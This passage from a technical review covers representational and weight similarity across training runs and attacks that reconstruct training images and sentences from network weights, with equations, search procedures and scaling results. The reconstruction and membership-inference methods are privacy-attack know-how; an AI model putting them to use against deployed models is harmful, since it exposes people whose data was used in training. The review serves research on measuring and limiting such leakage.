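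$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar{K}^A_{ij}\,\bar{K}^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar{K}^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar{K}^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

Reordering the units doesn't change any dot product, so it doesn't change the score.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used CKA to test how much the training examples themselves matter. They trained pairs of networks on datasets drawn from the same source and varied the share of examples the two datasets had in common. The table gives the values at each end of the straight lines they fitted.

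| Networks and data | CKA with no shared examples | CKA with all examples shared |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers, TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Small language models, Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Variational autoencoders, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Classifiers and language models are more similar when their training sets share examples, but most of the similarity remains when they share none. That similarity must come from general properties the datasets have in common, the task, or the architecture. High CKA between two networks is therefore poor evidence that they trained on the same individual images. Even when the CIFAR-100 classifiers trained on all the same examples, their CKA was 0.57, though there is no accepted threshold for calling two networks similar.

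Networks trained on the same images can learn very different representations if their labels differ, so "the same data" has to include the labels. Li and colleagues built a set of images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit, then trained networks on them with different labels. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, the fitted CKA was about 0.01. When both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour, it was about 0.65.

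These scores also need a baseline from untrained networks, because a researcher could otherwise easily mistake an effect of the architecture for one of the data. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares networks by the share of nearest neighbours they have in common, where an input's nearest neighbours are the other inputs a network places closest to it. Untrained language models from the same family already had an overlap between 0.4 and 0.8. Trained models had an overlap of only 0.2 to 0.4 with untrained ones, so training replaces much of the initial arrangement.

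Two networks can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another. If one network stretches the distances between inputs unevenly but keeps them in the same order, every input keeps its nearest neighbours, but CKA can fall. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that such differences between measures explain much of the current disagreement over whether large models converge. It also proves, for two simple kinds of model, that the training procedure or the objective determines which measures reliably show agreement between runs. Several predictions from these theorems failed on trained networks that didn't meet their assumptions.

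Coarse structure seems to recur more reliably than fine detail. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports an example from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break another model's internal activity into separate features. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in a run with a different seed. With 32,768 features, only 54.5% did.

### Similar weights

Mode connectivity is the study of whether low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. In 2018 two research groups found that curved paths often do. A straight path is a harder test, because it passes through averages of the two sets of weights. The usual score is the error barrier, which is the highest error along the line minus the average error at its ends. The two absolute-value networks each have zero error, but the barrier between them is large.

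In the 2020 paper *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested when training runs diverge. They trained one network for a while, copied it, finished training the two copies on differently ordered data, and checked for a barrier on the straight path between the final weights. When they copied the network at the very start, standard image classifiers ended up with a barrier between them, despite identical starting weights. When they waited until about 3% of the way through training for a small CIFAR-10 network, or about 20% for a larger ImageNet one, the barrier disappeared. Randomness early in training thus helps determine which region of weight space a run ends in, and later randomness matters much less.

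Networks with different starting weights also have the permutation problem. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered one network's units to match the other's before averaging. For very wide networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, this removed the barrier almost entirely. Reordering worked less well on narrower networks, and they found a pair of networks for which no reordering would work. A successful match shows only that two networks lie in one connected low-error region. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's measurements suggest that such regions can be very large, so the aligned weights may still be far from equal, as they were in the Fashion-MNIST networks.

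In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that networks with the same architecture rely on a small shared set of directions in weight space, even when their training data differ. For each layer, they stack the weights of many models, subtract the mean, and find the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They rebuild each model from those directions alone. Using about 500 vision transformers from a public repository, they found a 16-dimensional subspace and used it to rebuild five other models. The rebuilt models had an average accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

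Much of their evidence comes from models with a common starting point. Their 500 Mistral models are sets of small add-on weights for a single base model, and their 50 Llama models are all fine-tuned from another base model. Subtracting the mean removes the base weights, but updates that start from the same base may still tend to point in the same directions. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that the leading directions of pretrained weight matrices stayed stable during fine-tuning on correct labels but changed quickly when the labels were random.

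A better test uses nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. When rebuilt from a shared subspace, the classifiers averaged 77.91% accuracy, compared with 81.00% for the originals. Kaushik and colleagues call this significant, given the very low quality score they gave the collection. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many directions the subspace keeps, since a large enough subspace can rebuild any network. Their theory describes when a shared subspace can be estimated accurately, but they state that it does not prove one exists. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as a kind of data that models can generate, calls the finding "still preliminary".

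Models could share a truly universal subspace and still have very different weights. For example, the input weights $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ lie on the same line through zero, at opposite points. If models trained on unrelated datasets share a subspace, the subspace can't identify any one model's data. Traces of the data would have to be in the model's position within the subspace or in the part of its weights outside it.

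In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report indirect evidence that shared starting weights matter. They gave one language model a preference for a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those sequences. In some cases the second model acquired a stronger preference than any control model had. Among those cases in the Pythia family, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when both models came from the same pretrained network. It was 6.0 points when their pretrained networks shared only starting weights, 1.9 when they shared only the order of the data, and 0.8 when they shared neither. In the OLMo family, a shared training corpus mattered slightly more than shared starting weights, so the importance of starting weights may depend on the model.

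### Runs that match until something changes

Two networks can perform alike on every ordinary test and still respond very differently to further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements did not include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer the map. The runs differed only in their starting weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of one another.

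Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups. The models' best accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, with answers counted as correct if they were within 10 degrees. On new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median accuracy was 0.89, and models that failed the mixed test often did as well as those that passed. Pretraining loss was little help in identifying the best models, since only 2 of the top 15 were among the 27 with the lowest loss.

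The difference lay in the internal representations. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates to the hidden layers raised accuracy on the mixed test from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates didn't help. The researchers also trained two poor models to reproduce the hidden-layer activity of one of the best models, which raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to reproduce its outputs left their accuracy at about 0.07, even though their agreement with its next-token predictions rose slightly from about 81%. The experiments used a small artificial world, which limits how far the numbers apply elsewhere. However, Yang and Park also found that copying a stronger run's deep-layer representations improved generalisation in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights.

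The order of the training data can also leave a lasting difference between networks. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small digit classifiers from identical starting weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Those pairs still disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions, and their average CKA across two layers was about 0.86.

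A longer experiment with five pairs continued the shared training for 50,000 steps. The average CKA was still about 0.81 at the end, so the difference had not faded. Even so, the two networks in a pair held almost the same usable information. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the hidden layers, the average accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points with 500 examples per digit and by about 0.6 points with 50. The effect is modest and comes from small networks, but it shows that long identical training need not erase earlier differences.

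### What each inference needs

Reconstructing training data by inverting one network's equations doesn't require separate runs to agree in their outputs, representations or weights. A second run might have different examples on the margin, and the two sets of weights could then reveal different parts of the same training set.

A locally trained copy must agree with the hidden model it stands in for, but the kind of agreement needed depends on the copy's purpose. Similar training data may be enough to predict the hidden model's overall accuracy. Predicting its individual answers requires similar outputs on those particular inputs, which the Pythia runs often lacked even when trained on the same data. Predicting how it will respond to fine-tuning requires similar representations, and Yang and Park's results show that matching losses don't guarantee these. Agreement is harder to achieve when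 the copy is trained on distilled data, because its training data also differ from the hidden model's.

An attacker who wants the hidden model's actual weights needs the strongest form of agreement between runs, in which the weights themselves match, at least up to a reordering of the units. Nothing in the evidence suggests that training a separate copy from new random weights will achieve this. A match is more likely when both models are fine-tuned from the same known base. A shared base also helps the attacker infer a data mixture from weights, because they can compare how different data change the same starting weights.

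## How can examples be recovered from the final weights alone?

Under the stationarity condition, the weights equal a sum of the network's gradients at the training images, each scaled by a multiplier. An attacker with the weights and the architecture can compute the gradient for any image, so only the training images and their multipliers are unknown. Haim and colleagues start with a guessed set of images, then use gradient descent to adjust the images and multipliers so that the sum moves closer to the weights, which stay fixed.

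### The search

The attacker doesn't normally know the number of training examples, $n$, so the search starts with $m$ candidates, where $m$ is at least twice the largest plausible $n$. The candidates have fixed labels, half $+1$ and half $-1$, so there are enough of each label even if all the real examples belong to one class. Extra candidates do no harm, because a candidate can have a multiplier of zero, or two candidates can converge to the same image and split its multiplier. Each candidate starts as random noise, and each multiplier starts as a random number between 0 and 1.

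The main part of the reconstruction loss is the squared mismatch, added up over every weight:

$$L_{\text{stationary}} = \left\|\theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\, y_i\,\nabla\Phi(\theta;x_i)\right\|^2.$$

A second term, $\sum_i \max\{-\lambda_i, 0\}$, penalises negative multipliers, which dual feasibility rules out. In their experiments, Haim and colleagues raised the cut-off from zero to a small positive number, which pushes every candidate to contribute something. The third term is the prior, which penalises pixel values outside the range from $-1$ to $1$. Their images fall within this range because they subtract the average training image first. The search minimises a weighted sum of the three terms. It ignores primal feasibility and complementary slackness because both involve the size of the margin, which the attacker doesn't know.

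ReLU units cause a technical problem. The loss already contains a derivative of the network, and improving a candidate means differentiating again, this time with respect to its pixels. The derivative of a ReLU is a step, 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A step is flat on both sides, so its own derivative gives no hint that a small change to a pixel would bring a unit closer to switching on or off. The attack replaces the step with a smooth curve,

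$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha z}},$$

where $z$ is the unit's input and a larger $\alpha$ makes the rise steeper. The change affects only the derivatives, so the network's outputs stay the same.

The result of a run on the animal-and-vehicle classifier depends on the step size, the scale of the initial noise, the value of $\alpha$ and the cut-off for the multipliers. A run takes 100,000 steps, or about half an hour on one 2017-era graphics processor, so the 100 runs, each with different random settings, took about 50 hours.

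### Equations and unknowns

Stationarity gives one equation per weight, so the animal-and-vehicle classifier has 4,074,000 equations. The unknowns are the 1,536,000 pixel values in its 500 training images and one multiplier per image, so there are about 2.65 equations per unknown. Even with 1,000 candidates, the equations outnumber the unknowns by about a third.

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the examples can be recovered, because some of the equations may repeat one another. A two-layer linear network can have just as many weights, yet Shen and colleagues showed that its equations determine only one weighted sum of the examples. *No Prior, No Leakage* defines a "KKT set" as any set of inputs that satisfies the conditions for a given network. The real training set is one, but there may be others.

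Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, tested whether the number of trained weights predicts successful reconstruction. They used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks and a model with a fixed random first layer, and trained only the second layer. The model fitted every label once it had about as many trained weights as images, but the reconstruction error fell only when the number of trained weights was comparable to the total number of pixel values in the images, 307,200. With ten times that many weights, all 100 reconstructions looked like the originals. This model is easy to attack because its trained weights start at zero and satisfy their equation exactly, and the attacker knows the random layer.

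### Twenty points on a circle

Haim and colleagues first tried their attack on data simple enough to plot. They put 20 points on a circle, gave them alternating labels, and trained a three-layer network with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The search started from 100 random points and used no prior. It recovered all 20 training points, with a little noise.

Some candidates ended up away from the true points. To remove them, the researchers dropped every candidate with a multiplier below 5. They also kept only one candidate from any group lying within 0.03 of each other. Neither step uses the true points. Model inversion, which looks for inputs that produce extreme outputs, found only 7 of the 20 points. The test shows that the method can work, but this task is far easier than recovering photographs because the network has about a million weights and the data have only 60 unknowns.

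### Digits and photographs

The image tests used the animal-and-vehicle classifier and a similar network trained on 500 MNIST digits labelled odd or even. The digit network also classified every training image correctly, and its accuracy on new images was 88.0%. The best reconstructions were noisy but clearly recognisable. The search recovered dozens of training images, far more than could be seen by looking directly at the first layer's weights. Each of that layer's 1,000 units has 3,072 incoming weights, which can be displayed as a picture, and at most three or four of these pictures looked like a training image.

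As the theory predicts, only examples near the margin were reconstructed well. Haim and colleagues plotted each training image's best SSIM score against the network's output on it. The images with good scores had outputs close to the smallest in magnitude on their side of zero. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

The attack worked in several settings that violated the theorem's assumptions, including a network trained on random batches of 50 images and one with biases in every layer. Longer training generally helped, but reconstructions after 10,000 steps were similar in quality to those after a million. At 10,000 steps, the CIFAR network's training loss was about a thousand times higher than at a million, and the MNIST network had not yet fitted all its labels.

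The starting weights mattered much more. The main experiments drew the first layer's starting weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0001, at least a hundred times smaller than usual. The researchers showed weaker reconstructions from networks that had ordinary starting weights and were trained on only 10 or 50 images. They suspect that smaller starting weights bring the network close to a KKT point sooner.

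There is also a simpler reason to expect this. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of training images. With 500 images, those combinations cover at most 500 of the 3,072 directions. In the remaining directions, the weights keep their random starting values, which no combination of the training images can account for. If the starting weights are small, these leftover values are negligible.

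### Choosing among 100,000 candidates

Haim and colleagues needed the training set to pick the best of their 100,000 candidates. They also used it to improve those candidates, by averaging the one closest to each training image with any others that scored nearly as well.

This procedure can't create a recognisable photograph from pure noise. Among 100,000 random noise images, the best match would typically have a correlation of only about 0.08 with a given photograph. Someone without the originals could inspect the candidates by eye, which Oz and colleagues call slow but feasible. However, a blurry shape may resemble many photographs without being a copy of any.

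Loo and colleagues call the attack brittle because they could not reliably reproduce its results without carefully tuning its settings and the network's starting weights. They judged more than 70% of the reconstructions outside the top few to be poor. They also point out that choosing the best settings requires comparing the output with the training data, so a real attacker could not tune the attack this way.

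Other results from the same line of research support this assessment. Buzaglo and colleagues counted 40 good reconstructions from a two-class network trained on 500 images, so 92% of the training set fell below their SSIM threshold of 0.4. The original claim that the weights reveal a substantial number of training images still holds, but a gallery of the best 45 reconstructions gives little information about the other 455 images.

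Loo and colleagues also doubt that the attacked networks ever reached a KKT point. When they ran the attack, the squared length of the weight vector was about 333 before training and 377 after, so the network was still far from the theorem's limit, in which the starting weights no longer matter.

The first layer may explain why the attack works anyway. Its three million starting weights are so small that they contribute only about 0.03 to the 333, so almost all the initial length comes from the second layer. Gradient descent then builds the first layer almost entirely out of training images, even if the whole network is far from a KKT point.

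### Weight decay, more classes and other losses

Weight decay removes the need for unusually small initial weights. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so the random initial values fade unless training on the data maintains them. With some strengths of weight decay, Buzaglo and colleagues recovered considerably more images from networks with ordinary initial weights than from networks with small initial weights and no decay. The networks trained with decay also had more training examples on the margin.

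Weight decay also let them reconstruct training images from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Haim and colleagues had failed to do this. Their main example had 32 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, followed by two ordinary layers. Each filter is too small to hold a picture, so the information about each photograph must be spread across many weights. Reconstruction worked with small filters and with filters nearly as large as the image, but it failed on many networks with filters of intermediate size, and they could not explain why.

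For classifiers with more than two classes, the margin of an example is the gap between the correct class's output and the highest rival output:

$$\Phi_{y_i}(\theta;x_i) - \max_{j\neq y_i}\Phi_j(\theta;x_i).$$

The KKT conditions for this problem have a separate multiplier for each pairing of an example with a wrong class, which means nine per example when there are ten classes. A search over all of them failed, but Buzaglo and colleagues succeeded by using one multiplier per candidate and considering only its closest rival class. With 500 CIFAR-10 training images, a ten-class network yielded 101 good reconstructions, compared with 40 for the two-class network, probably because having more classes puts more examples on a boundary between two of them. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly.

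The same search works for networks trained with the squared loss and other regression losses, as long as training includes weight decay. These losses have no margin, but there is a related pattern, in which the search best recovers the examples with the highest remaining loss. In the weight-decay equation, an example's coefficient is proportional to the slope of its loss, so examples that the network fits badly contribute more to the weights.

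### Full-size photographs through an encoder

Oz and colleagues extended the attack to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels by attacking only a small part of a large model. In transfer learning, a developer often takes a public image encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trains a small classifier on the embeddings without changing the encoder. For each of four encoders (ViT, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP), Oz and colleagues trained one classifier on 100 images of food and another on 100 images of wildlife, each with 500 hidden units. Seven of the eight classifiers had an accuracy above 95% on new images, much higher than that of the networks in the earlier attacks.

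The attack first recovers embeddings from the classifier's weights, using the search described above. For each one, it then looks for a picture whose embedding points in nearly the same direction. Many of the pictures clearly resembled particular training images. Reconstruction also worked without excessive training. In a test with DINO, the number of good matches levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new images was still improving at 10,000.

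Turning an embedding back into a picture adds information that did not come from the classifier's weights. For three of the encoders, the researchers generated the picture with an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking images. For CLIP, they used an image generator already trained on many other pictures. This generator produces a plausible photograph even from an inaccurate embedding, and some of its results matched the training image only in subject. The similarity between the recovered and true embeddings is therefore better evidence of what the classifier's weights contain than the pictures are.

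Each conversion took about 30 minutes, so converting 25,000 candidates would have taken more than a year on one processor. Oz and colleagues instead sorted the candidates from a DINO-based classifier into 1,000 clusters by similarity, averaged the members of the 45 largest, and converted only those averages. Clustering should help because searches from different random starting points tend to reach the same real example, while failed searches end in different places. Many of the resulting pictures resembled a training image, although no step had used the training set.

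The number of clusters affects the result. In a test on CIFAR-10 candidates, whose pictures could be checked directly, any number above a low threshold gave many good reconstructions, but finding the best number required the originals. The attack also worked poorly on classifiers with only a single linear layer, which are common in transfer learning. All the tests kept the encoder fixed, so they don't cover cases where a developer fine-tunes the whole model.

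### When searches agree on the wrong image

Searches may agree on an image that isn't a training example. Some networks have a built-in symmetry, such as always giving the same output for an image and its mirror image. The two images then have identical gradients with respect to the weights, so the stationarity equation can't distinguish them. Recovering either version would count as success. But Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues found in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) that candidates often drift towards the average of all the equivalent versions. For mirror symmetry, this is the original blended with its reflection. Clustering could mistake such a blend for a training example, because many searches would arrive at it.

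Part of the explanation is that a symmetric candidate stays symmetric. If a candidate equals its own mirror image, the loss changes equally with each pixel and its reflection, so a gradient step alters both by the same amount. This doesn't explain why candidates approach the symmetric image, and the researchers say the failure is still not fully understood.

They tried two remedies. The first repeatedly adds back some of the asymmetry that a candidate had earlier in the search. The second generates candidates with an untrained convolutional network, as in the encoder attack. For 50 MNIST digits and mirror symmetry, the average dissimilarity score, where lower is better, was 0.464 with the original method, 0.429 with the first remedy and 0.285 with the second. The larger improvement thus came from the remedy that makes a stronger assumption about what images look like. On 50 CIFAR-10 images,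 the first remedy made the score slightly worse.

### How far the attack scales

The largest published test of this attack on raw images appears to be also by Buzaglo and colleagues, who used 5,000 CIFAR-100 photographs and a network with 10,000 units in each hidden layer. The table compares this test with smaller ones, counting one unknown per input value and one multiplier per training example.

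| Test | Training examples | Weights | Weights per unknown | Good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues, points on a circle | 20 | 1.0 million | about 17,000 | 20 |
| Buzaglo and colleagues, two classes | 10 | 0.16 million | 5.1 | 10 |
| Buzaglo and colleagues, two classes | 500 | 4.1 million | 2.7 | 40 |
| Buzaglo and colleagues, 100 classes | 5,000 | 132 million | 8.6 | a few dozen |

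The attack recovered only about 1% of the training set from the 5,000-image network, even though that network has more weights per unknown than the one from which the attack recovered all ten images. Most of the 5,000 images were on or near the margin, so the theory doesn't rule out recovering them. Either the weights were too far from satisfying the equation, or the search missed recoverable images.

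Shen and colleagues address the second possibility. The reconstruction loss has large flat regions where ordinary gradient descent stalls. Their method, sample splitting, replaces a stuck candidate with several copies and divides its multiplier among them. The loss is unchanged while the copies are identical, but moving them apart in the right direction can lower it, even when moving the original could not. Adding this step improved several existing attacks. An attacker who already has the images and only wants to know which were in the training set doesn't need to search over pixels. The gradients are then known, and the multipliers enter the equation linearly. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the same equation, including its weight-decay version, for this easier task, called membership inference.

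More recent work has expanded the range of architectures more than the size of the datasets. Iurada and colleagues report that their method also works on deep residual networks, which have skip connections. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) still used 500 CIFAR-10 images to compare its attack with earlier ones. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on artificial data and CIFAR-10, but it needs the starting weights as well as the final ones.

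The amount of computation required is one obstacle to larger tests. A full step of the search needs the gradient with respect to every weight at every candidate, so the computation is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of weights. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data to keep the same number of equations per unknown, ten times as many images require about a hundred times as much computation per step.

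Most practical image classifiers also have far too few weights for this kind of recovery. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs, which contain about 193 billion pixel values at 224 by 224 pixels. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has about 26 million weights, which provide enough equations to recover only about 170 such photographs. Counting pixels exaggerates the difficulty, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and a photograph can be described well with far fewer numbers. The encoder attack benefits from this because it solves for the 768 numbers in each embedding instead of the 150,528 in each picture.

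## How much more can be recovered when the starting weights are known?

Subtracting the starting weights from the final ones removes the random values that obscure the training images in attacks on the final weights alone.

Fine-tuning and federated learning both expose starting weights, but not always all of them. A developer who adapts a classifier to new classes usually replaces its last layer, and the new layer's starting values may be random and private. In federated learning, the central server has each device's weights from before and after every round of training. Each device sees successive versions of the shared model, but the changes between them reflect data from many devices. Loo and colleagues point out that any earlier checkpoint can take the place of the original starting weights.

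### Wide networks are nearly linear in their weights

Training barely changes any single weight in a very wide network, because many tiny changes together are enough to move the output. While the weights $\theta$ stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is almost a linear function of them:

$$\Phi(\theta;x) \approx \Phi(\theta_0;x) + (\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x).$$

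This is the network's first-order expansion. It becomes exact in the limit of infinite width, where each image's gradient stays fixed throughout training. Training then depends on the images only through the dot products of their gradients, $K(x,x') = \nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x)\cdot\nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x')$. This function is called the neural tangent kernel.

Loo and colleagues use this regime to find an equation for the change in the weights. Under gradient flow with the squared loss, and ignoring a constant factor, the weights move at the rate

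$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \Phi(\theta_t;x_i)\big)\,\nabla\Phi(\theta_t;x_i).$$

Each example moves the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its current error. If the gradients stay fixed, only the errors change over time, and adding up the movement until a stopping time $T$ gives

$$\theta_f-\theta_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \int_0^T \big(y_i-\Phi(\theta_t;x_i)\big)\,dt.$$

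The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is therefore the example's error accumulated over the whole run. Examples that the network is slow to fit have large coefficients. After full convergence, a coefficient is zero only if training on the other examples alone would fit that example's label exactly. In the experiments, images with larger coefficients had lower reconstruction errors, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.75.

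This resembles the stationarity condition, but it doesn't require a homogeneous network, a margin or weights that grow forever. It also holds at any stopping time, so training need not converge. The attack adjusts $m$ candidate images $\hat{x}_j$ and their coefficients $\hat\alpha_j$ to minimise

$$\Big\|\,\theta_f-\theta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\alpha_j\,\nabla\Phi(\theta_f;\hat{x}_j)\Big\|^2.$$

The gradients here are computed at the final weights, which worked slightly better than computing them at the starting weights. Using both sets of gradients worked better still but took twice as long.

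### Exact recovery at infinite width

Loo and colleagues prove that, for training images scaled to length 1, driving this loss to zero recovers the entire training set as the width goes to infinity. The reason is visible when the square is expanded. Every term is a dot product of two gradients, so in the limit the loss contains only kernel values:

$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j) - 2\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\hat\alpha_j K(x_i,\hat{x}_j) + \sum_{i,j}\hat\alpha_i\hat\alpha_j K(\hat{x}_i,\hat{x}_j).$$

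The training set can be pictured as one arrangement of coefficients at points on a sphere, and the candidates as another. The expression is then a squared distance between the two arrangements, known as the maximum mean discrepancy. The neural tangent kernel is universal on the sphere, meaning that sums of kernel functions can approximate any continuous function. If a training image has no candidate at the same point, some continuous function is large at that image and zero at every other training image and every candidate. The two arrangements give different weighted totals for this function, so the distance between them can't be zero.

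The same argument fails for a linear classifier because its kernel, the ordinary dot product, is not universal. Under this kernel, the distance between the two datasets that gave the same weights in the earlier worked example is zero.

The theorem does not guarantee that a search will reach zero loss. It also does not provide an attack at infinite width, because computing the loss there requires kernel values between the candidates and the unknown training images.

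### Width, dataset size and drift

Loo and colleagues tested the attack on finite networks using the same odd-or-even digits and animal-and-vehicle photographs. They trained the networks on 20 to 500 images. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units, with biases and ordinary starting weights. Each search used twice as many candidates as training images, with the same settings throughout.

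Smaller training sets were easier to reconstruct, and wider networks yielded more images. For a given network, the reconstructions were good up to a certain number of images, then became much worse. In a network with 1,024 units per layer trained on 200 digits, the drop came at about 80 images, even though the network has about 12 weights for every unknown. At a width of 4,096, the reconstructions that Loo and colleagues show look the same as the originals apart from slight noise.

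They attribute much of the shortfall in narrower networks to drift, meaning that the gradients change during training. To measure it, they compared the table of kernel values at the start, $K_0$, with the one at the end, $K_f$:

$$d(K_0,K_f) = 1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_0^{\top}K_f)}{\|K_0\|\,\|K_f\|}.$$

This distance is zero if the two tables are identical up to an overall scale factor. Across widths and dataset sizes, average reconstruction error was larger when the distance was larger. Network width could explain this correlation, because a wider network also provides more equations per unknown. But reconstruction also improved at the same width when Loo and colleagues trained the first-order expansion itself, which cannot drift. Networks with ten classes drifted less than those with two, and their training images were easier to recover.

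Early stopping generally improved the results too, even when the network still fitted its labels poorly. One possible reason is that the kernel has had less time to drift. Another is that examples contribute more equally early in training, so hard examples do not dominate.

Knowing the starting weights did not always produce better images than the attack of Haim and colleagues. With 500 training images and about 1,000 units per layer, the new attack was clearly better on roughly the first 50 digits, after which both did poorly. On the photographs, its results were worse than the two best published sets from the older attack, though they could be better with a wider or linearised network. The comparison favours the older attack because its settings were tuned using the original training images.

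In a more realistic test, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, a convolutional network with skip connections, from public weights. They used one image of each of 200 bird species, two per class from CIFAR-100 or five per class from CIFAR-10, so each training set had 50 to 200 images. Fine-tuning should suit the attack, because other research suggests that the kernel changes mostly in the first few passes of training from scratch. They also made the task easier with a very small step size, frozen normalisation layers, high-precision arithmetic and the hybrid loss. Even so, they recovered only some of the images and describe the quality as limited. They show the best reconstructions but give no scores, so the experiment is evidence of some leakage but doesn't measure how much.

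### Simulating the training run

Tian and colleagues measured how far ResNet-18 is from the linear regime. For each training image, they calculated the cosine similarity between its gradients at different points in training, where 1 means the direction never changes. The average was 0.60 for ResNet-18, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for simple fully connected networks, where it rose with width. When an image's gradient changes direction as much as it does in ResNet-18, no single gradient can represent the image's total contribution to the weights.

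Their method, Simulation of training Dynamics (SimuDy), avoids the linear approximation by repeating the training. It starts with a set of dummy images made of random noise and gives them random labels, with equal numbers in each class. It then trains a copy of the network on them, beginning from the true starting weights $\theta_0$ and ending at simulated final weights $\hat\theta_f$. The reconstruction loss compares the simulated change in the weights with the real one:

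$$1-\frac{(\theta_f-\theta_0)\cdot(\hat\theta_f-\theta_0)}{\|\theta_f-\theta_0\|\,\|\hat\theta_f-\theta_0\|} + \gamma\,\text{TV}(\hat{x}).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two changes. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours smooth images. SimuDy calculates how each dummy pixel affected the result of the whole simulated run, adjusts the pixels to lower the loss, and trains again from $\theta_0$. It limits the size of the simulated gradients because noise images can otherwise make them explode.

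The attacker may not know the step size or the batch size (the number of images used in each training step). When the true batch size was 20, guesses of 12 and 32 worked about as well as the correct value, as long as the attacker chose a suitable step size for each guess. A poor step size produces a higher loss within about 50 search steps, so the attacker can find a good one without the original images.

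The table gives average SSIM scores for ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 images, with the method of Loo and colleagues for comparison.

| Training images | SimuDy | Loo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

SimuDy is clearly better, and many of its images are recognisable. Tian and colleagues counted about 80 of the 120 images in the largest test as reconstructed. But the average scores are far below Buzaglo and colleagues' threshold of 0.4, so that count depends on a more lenient visual judgement.

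Some of the quality also comes from the smoothness penalty. For 20 training images, the average score was 0.31 with the best penalty and 0.18 without one. The penalty is a prior, so the score without it better reflects what the weights contain.

The number of dummy images also affects the reconstruction. When Tian and colleagues used 20 dummies to attack a network trained on 40 images, the loss stalled at about 0.2, and some results looked like blends of two training images. Loo and colleagues saw similar blends when they used too few candidates, and they proved a link between their attack and dataset distillation, which a later section explains. With 60 dummies, Tian and colleagues' loss fell to about 0.08. Forty of the dummies matched the training images, and the other 20 became images with little influence on the weights. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set can therefore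 choose a high number of dummies.

In another test, the search started from photographs instead of noise. It still recovered the main objects correctly, but the backgrounds kept traces of the starting photographs. Tian and colleagues suggest that a classifier's gradients depend mostly on the main object, so the weights contain less information about the background.

SimuDy also recovered ten ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from a vision transformer. The same approach worked on TinyBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentences. Of the 15 sentences that Tian and colleagues list, five were recovered exactly, while most of the others had words missing, repeated or out of order. "Andy promised that we would go" became "we promised that andy would go", which has the same words but a different meaning.

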